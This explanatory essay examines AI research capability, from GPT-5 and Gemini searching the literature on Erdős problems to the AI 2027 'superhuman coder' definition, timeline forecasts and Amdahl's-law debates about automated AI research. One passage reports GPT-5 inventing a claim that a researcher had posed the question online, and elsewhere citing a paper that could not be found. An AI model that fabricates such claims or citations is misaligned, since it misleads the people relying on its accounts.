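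Another contributor, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, thinks GPT-5 saved him between one and three hours when he asked it whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. In 22 seconds it gave him a proof based on a known lemma he had never heard of. Later it cited a paper he couldn't find. When he complained, it gave him a highly relevant one but got the authors' names wrong.

Search settled ten of almost 700 open problems, or about one in seventy. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) later tested Google's model on 700 problems marked as open. The model found more solutions that were already in the literature than apparently new ones, though accounts differ slightly on the numbers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts eight existing solutions and five apparently new ones, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts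 nine and four.

Models have since gone beyond search. In January 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) described the first recognised case in which an AI solved an Erdős problem by itself and nobody could find an earlier solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple variations on known techniques. It names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. These achievements are evidence about reasoning, whereas the 2025 episode was evidence about search.

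A failed search can make it less likely that a published solution exists, though it can't prove that none does. Suppose that 2% of the problems marked as open have a published solution, and that a model finds it 80% of the time. If the model finds nothing, the chance that a solution has been published falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Bloom and others have begun to post failed searches on the site for this reason, which should save mathematicians from spending months on problems that somebody solved decades ago.

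### Does looking it up count?

Bubeck and colleagues also describe a case where GPT-5 seems to have retained a proof but not its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes. It gave several bad arguments and made up a claim that one of them had already asked the question online, then produced an elegant and correct proof. They were excited until they learned that the same proof was in a paper posted nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro again in a new session, it found the paper.

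Here a search made up for a failure of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI tests memory directly, call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" and argue that external search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences. They don't accept search as a substitute for memory, and warn that mistaking one for the other could lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

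One could reply that only results matter. If a system with a search engine gives the right drug dose more often than a doctor does from memory, it's better at that task. People don't think less of a lawyer for looking up a statute. Nilsson's employment test and the HLMI definition both measure a machine by its work, and Majumdar's budget explicitly allows tools.

This reply seems right for published facts. Search is fast, takes few resources, and provides a source that somebody can check. It's a much weaker answer to the second problem, the lack of a memory for experience. A program can save and index notes about its work, but the notes contain only what it selected to record, and it has to start a search to use them. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks like one who deteriorated suddenly last winter, without deciding to look for similar cases. A system that has to form a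 query first could miss the resemblance and produce worse results.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Hendrycks and colleagues define human-level AI, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people. Search should clearly count towards Replacement AI. For human-level AI, an evaluator could test the system with and without a search engine and publish both scores. The gap would show how much the system depends on search, which matters if it has to work offline or with information that no search engine covers.

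### What search can't supply

Some knowledge has been recorded but can't be obtained. In the review of gaze research, Figalová and colleagues selected 922 papers to read in full but couldn't obtain 63 of them. Other knowledge exists only in people's heads, like Byrnes's ideas about his lidar, or in a laboratory's private files.

In an example from Bubeck and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro predicted a result that it couldn't have looked up. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who studies how a drug that interferes with the use of sugar affects immune cells, showed the model some unpublished data. It predicted that briefly exposing cells to the drug while turning them into a cancer treatment would make them better at killing cancer cells. His laboratory had already found this but hadn't published it.

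The prediction was valuable, and a model that has read widely can probably make many others like it. But it was only a prediction. Unutmaz knew it was correct because his laboratory had grown and tested the cells, and a faster search wouldn't have made them grow faster.

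## The superhuman coder: a definition that requires thirty times human speed

A fast machine might achieve much more in AI research than in biology, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, whereas cells take weeks to grow however clever the scientist is. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, builds on this idea. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, summarises it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. In his summary, AI systems come close to fully automating an AI company's coding early in 2027. Research then speeds up, and within about a year AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario calls an AI that can take over the coding a "superhuman coder", and defines it partly by a numerical speed requirement.

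*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the full definition of a superhuman coder. The company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.

### The definition part by part

The definition covers only the coding involved in AI research, such as writing the code for an experiment, and not deciding which experiments to run. The agents must handle coding tasks from every researcher's area of expertise. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least average "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, but the definition doesn't require it.

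Suppose a company has 200 research engineers. With a superhuman coder, it could run 6,000 agents, each finishing in 80 minutes what takes the company's best engineer a 40-hour week. Together they would write 900 times as much code as 200 engineers who were all as good as the best one. The company would still have 95% of its computing power for training and experiments.

Lifland and Jurkovic say explicitly that "thirty times faster" refers to completion time, so the agents needn't write or think at thirty times human speed. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as the engineer would qualify if it needed only a third as many steps. False starts count toward completion time, so an agent that writes a hundred times as fast could still fail if it spent most of its time on them.

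The time limit includes waiting. If a task takes the engineer five hours, including half an hour of waiting for tests to run, the agent has ten minutes for the whole task. It must shorten the tests, because they alone would exceed the limit by twenty minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic mention a similar delay from compiling, the step that turns code into a runnable program, and think AI systems can probably work around it.

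The words "on average" are ambiguous. The engineer might take an hour on each of ten tasks, while an agent finishes nine of them in a minute each and the tenth in half an hour. The agent's ten speed ratios average 54, well above the required 30. But it takes 39 minutes to do what takes the engineer 600, so it is only 15 times as fast overall. Overall speed is a better guide to when the work will be done, and by that standard an agent this slow on a tenth of its tasks isn't a superhuman coder.

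### How speed enters the forecast

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods for forecasting the superhuman coder extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Unlike METR, they count an AI as succeeding only if it finishes at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. They say this condition wouldn't have changed METR's results, because running the models cost less than paying people would have.

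The starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and they assumed that horizons were doubling about every 4.5 months. They disagreed about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of human work. Lifland's was ten years, mainly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones and that METR had timed people who were slower than the best engineers. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the trend would take a little under four years to reach Jurkovic's figure and about six to reach Lifland's. (Their model gives earlier dates because the doublings may get faster and AI may speed up the research.)

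They then add four months for the agents to become thirty times faster and cheaper than people, which is less than they allow for a single doubling of the horizon. The thirtyfold speed therefore has little effect on the median forecast, although it is the most striking part of the definition. But their 80% interval for this step is wide, from half a month to 30 months.

The adjustment is small partly because agents were already fast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that agents were on average about five times faster than people and five to ten times cheaper. They had forecast that going from human speed and cost to thirty times better would take 6.9 months, so they cut this by about half. The cut is reasonable for speed, because going from 5 to 30 times human speed takes 2.6 doublings, compared with 4.9 when starting from human speed.

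The 6.9-month figure is based mostly on falling prices. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance typically falls about fiftyfold a year. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, the cost had fallen about tenfold in four months. To convert lower costs into faster work, Lifland assumed that agents would save money mainly by taking fewer steps. If an agent costs a dollar a minute, cutting the cost of a job from $30 to $1 also cuts the time from 30 minutes to one minute.

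This doesn't work when the price falls because each token costs less. In Epoch AI's data, speed rose only about 3.5 times while the price fell 300-fold, so a thirtyfold fall in price might make an agent only about twice as fast. Lifland widened his range to account for this. Large models also tend to write more slowly than small ones, so the 30-month end of the interval is quite believable.

Their other method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. It then adds the months needed to close each gap between that benchmark and real work at an AI company. The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates. All the figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

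| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger, more complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed, at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

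Speed and cost make up 16% to 18% of the total in each column. The forecasters disagree much more about whether AI will cope with vague goals, where FutureSearch's figure is six times Jurkovic's. Lifland and Jurkovic also doubted that 2025 AI systems would gain much from extra time. They guessed that a system with a 40% success rate at human speed and cost would reach only 45% to 50% given ten times as long. If they were right, the agents failed mainly because they couldn't do the tasks even with more time.

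After allowing for factors outside the models, the median forecasts for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of early 2028, and every author considered 2027 roughly the most likely year.

### Milestones without the thirtyfold condition

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) made a less demanding milestone its main one. An "automated coder" can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, meaning that if the company had it today, the system alone, using up to 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive as all the human coders working without AI.

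The new definition has no speed multiple but requires the system to match the staff's total throughput. An agent that took twice as long as a person on each task could still qualify if the company could afford enough copies and the work could be split among them. Human speed is still a condition in the model's time-horizon measurements. Lifland told AXRP that an AI succeeds in these only if it solves the task at least as efficiently as a human would.

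The group's broadest human-level milestone is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The practical test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

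| Milestone | Tasks | Compared with | Speed | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | coding for AI research | the company's best engineer | 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per engineer | 5% of the company's |
| Automated coder | an AI company's coding | its whole coding staff without AI | no multiple, but equal total output | 5% of the company's |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs | top human experts | none stated | half of the country's, for a tenth of the jobs |

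The TED-AI limit is so generous that doing all 95% at once would take almost five times the computing power the country has for AI. A TED-AI could therefore exist for years before it replaced most office workers. It would also have to be reasonably fast, since remote jobs have meetings and deadlines, but it wouldn't need to be faster than the people it replaces.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project described the automated coder more simply, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company will ever face this choice, and that losing the engineers could be anything from catastrophic to trivial. The respondent conceded these weaknesses and asked for a better idea.

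Another problem with the layoff test is that speed can hide gaps in coverage. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's coding extremely fast but can't do the remaining 5%. The company might still prefer to keep the AI and struggle with the rest. The AI would then pass the test without having fully automated the company's coding.

Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. With median settings, the April 2025 time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming that doublings would get faster. The December 2025 model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up progress before the milestone. The estimate fell partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. The project attributes about a year each to slower growth in computing power and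 staff, to the computing power that experiments use, and to revised estimates for other settings.

With Lifland's settings, the same model put the automated coder in late 2030, about a year before the superhuman coder. The gap roughly shows how much the stricter requirement for speed and numbers delays the predicted date, although the two dates come from slightly different calculations. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and thought AI companies might run short of training data.

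By April 2026 the forecast dates for the automated coder had moved earlier again, to June 2028 with Kokotajlo's median settings and November 2029 with Lifland's. Most of the difference comes from the 80% time horizon they think the system will need, which is one year for Kokotajlo and 125 years for Lifland. The seven doublings between those horizons would take well over two years at the recent pace, but they add only 14 months in the model because later doublings take less time.

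With Kokotajlo's settings, superintelligence follows the automated coder by about a year. TED-AI is an easier milestone than superintelligence, so it would arrive by mid-2029.

### Why faster coding may not mean much faster research

In April 2025, Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress (improvements in AI software) by a factor of 5.5. Lifland estimated a factor of 8.5. Both are well below thirty because research involves more than coding.

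Amdahl's law, the formula for the value of extra copies, also gives the overall speedup when AI accelerates only part of the work. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Gain when s = 30 | Gain if AI did its share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 23 times | 100 times |

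If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it thirty times faster less than doubles the pace of research. Coding would have to take up 85% of the time for that speedup alone to reach Jurkovic's 5.5 times, and 91% to reach Lifland's 8.5 times. The 6,000 agents in the earlier example don't help much either, because even instant coding wouldn't speed up the other work.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses this argument against the whole scenario. *AI 2027* estimates how long each later milestone would take if only humans did the research and their computing power stayed the same, then divides that time by the expected speed-up. The "superhuman AI researcher" in the table below can do the best human researcher's job faster and more cheaply. The "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best human.

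| Step | Years with humans alone | Speed-up at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 times |

Together these steps would take people well over a century. With the speed-ups, they take eight months, nine months and a little under five months, or less than two years in total. The model's total is lower still, because the speed-up keeps growing during each step and reaches 2,000 times at the end.

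The critic objects that such factors require AI to accelerate practically everything. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and each takes up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is no better than people at ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up by at most a factor of 100. The activities could include work that doesn't look like research, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations or managing training runs. In the critic's experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

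### How the AI Futures Project replies

The scenario anticipates this objection and argues that better choices can make up for slow work. Suppose a team has to try ten ideas, on average, to find one that works, and each takes a week. An AI that chooses well enough to find a good idea in two attempts makes the team five times as fast, even if every experiment still takes a week. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but here the AI has removed most of it.

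This reply is convincing for an AI with superb research taste. It's much less convincing for the superhuman coder, because the definition doesn't require it to choose experiments. The critic also expects AI to be able to code experiments long before it can choose them. If so, Amdahl's law would limit progress soon after the superhuman coder arrives, which is when the scenario most depends on a speedup.

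Another reply comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not help write the scenario. He says that each milestone describes the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher therefore has to beat human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold it back. If it is at least as good as people at everything and thirty times faster, none of the work is left at human speed.

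In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone. But the critic now suspects that the milestones will take longer to reach, because a superhuman AI researcher defined this broadly must be close to superhuman at everything, and people would have to build it without help from such a system. The dispute has therefore moved from speed to task coverage, particularly how quickly AI will improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

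Greenblatt's reply also does not affect the superhuman coder milestone. That milestone includes only engineering, so much of the work could remain at human speed after AI reaches it.

A broad definition doesn't remove the need to wait for experiments either. A training run that takes three weeks on the company's chips takes three weeks whoever wrote the code. One defender of the scenario agreed that this could be very important, but guessed that much better taste and flawless code could make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. The guess rests on an impression that the median employee at an AI company uses computing power about a tenth as effectively as the best one. Extrapolating from that gap to a system far beyond any human is a big leap. The AI Futures Project's later model treats computing power for experiments as a limit, and the project expects further gains in coding to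 matter less and less as a company runs short of computing power.

### The slow-company thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate how much progress an AI company would gain from faster staff by asking how much it would lose if its staff were slower. They compare three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
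|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above the present median | typical of a leading AI company | everyone world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers match the best human and work fifty times as fast. This is a later stage than the superhuman coder. The speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the AI researchers are only about 17 times as fast as a person during working hours.

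Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time, even though both have the same computing power. If a fiftyfold cut in working time slows progress that much, a fiftyfold increase should speed it up by a similar amount. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about twenty times as fast.

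Someone who expects a small gain from automation therefore has to explain why slowness would hurt more than speed would help. One good explanation is that a week is too short to learn a codebase, plan a project and recover from mistakes, so SlowCorp would lose much of its time getting started. Another is that AI companies might have settled on a balance between staff and chips at which extra staff would add little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water gets very little wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves the harvest.

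Greenblatt and Lifland doubt the wheat comparison because the computing power used in AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012, with no sign that the number or speed of researchers was wrong for it. A reader who commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) replied that the bottleneck is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models, not total computing power, and that this number hasn't grown in the same way. If every serious test of an idea uses a tenth of the company's chips, it can run only ten at once, whether it has 4,000 researchers or 200,000.

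The strongest defence of symmetry involves imaginary aliens whose researchers are fifty times slower than ours. They could run the same thought experiment and ask whether human speed would help them. Using the wheat argument, they would conclude that they had already reached the right balance, and the authors expect that they would be wrong. This shows that nobody should assume the present speed is special, but it doesn't show that more speed always helps.

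Even if the argument succeeds completely, fifty times the working time, fifty times the staff and better researchers produce only about twenty times the progress. Both authors are sympathetic to the idea of very rapid progress, so the figure is a useful check on the assumption that research speeds up as much as the researchers do.

### Evidence on how much AI speeds up research

The time horizons that the 2025 forecast relied on can be checked against decent evidence. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes had doubled every 4.5 months, it would have reached about 95 minutes in February 2026. METR estimated 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Progress was a little slower than forecast but well within the uncertainty, although METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

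Evidence about the speed of research is weaker. The AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that Anthropic researchers had claimed in a survey that AI more than doubled their productivity. But it also cited a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. Surveys of this kind measure researchers' impressions better than they measure how quickly researchers finish their work.

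Making individual researchers more productive also speeds up overall progress by a smaller amount. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that agents able to match the best humans on RE-Bench might make many researchers 50% more productive, but speed up algorithmic progress by only about 15%, because researchers would still have to wait for chips to run experiments. They gave a range of 5% to 60% for the speedup in algorithmic progress at that stage. In the scenario itself, AI makes software progress 50% faster by early 2026, towards the upper end of that range.

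OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that failures, more than speed, now limit the gain. Suppose an agent takes a thirtieth of the time a person would, checking its work takes a tenth, and the person redoes every task the agent fails. Each task then takes 67% of the original time on average (3% for the agent, 10% for checking and 54% for redoing failures), so the work goes 1.5 times as fast. If such tasks make up half of a researcher's time, research as a whole goes 1.2 times as fast.

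An infinitely fast agent would raise the 1.5 only to 1.6, while raising the success rate from 46% to 80% would double it to 3. The checking time is invented, and people can often rescue a failed attempt instead of starting again, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. More speed adds little when an agent already works thirty times as fast as a person but fails at about half of its tasks.

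The agents' success rates also varied widely by type of work, as the Amdahl objection predicts. Models were still failing to design useful AI evaluations in November 2026, so there is little sign yet of the research taste that the AI Futures Project relies on to answer the objection.

Kokotajlo would prefer to forecast from direct measurements of how much AI speeds up coding. If researchers had repeated a good study of this every six months for several years, he could extend the trend to the date when AI makes every engineer ten times as productive. Such a study would time one group of programmers with AI tools and another without them on similar work. The times would include the hours people spend checking and correcting, which neither a time horizon nor a count of lines of code captures.

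Leaders of AI companies, who can see internal data, don't claim to know the answer either. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the signatories of a statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it's "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".
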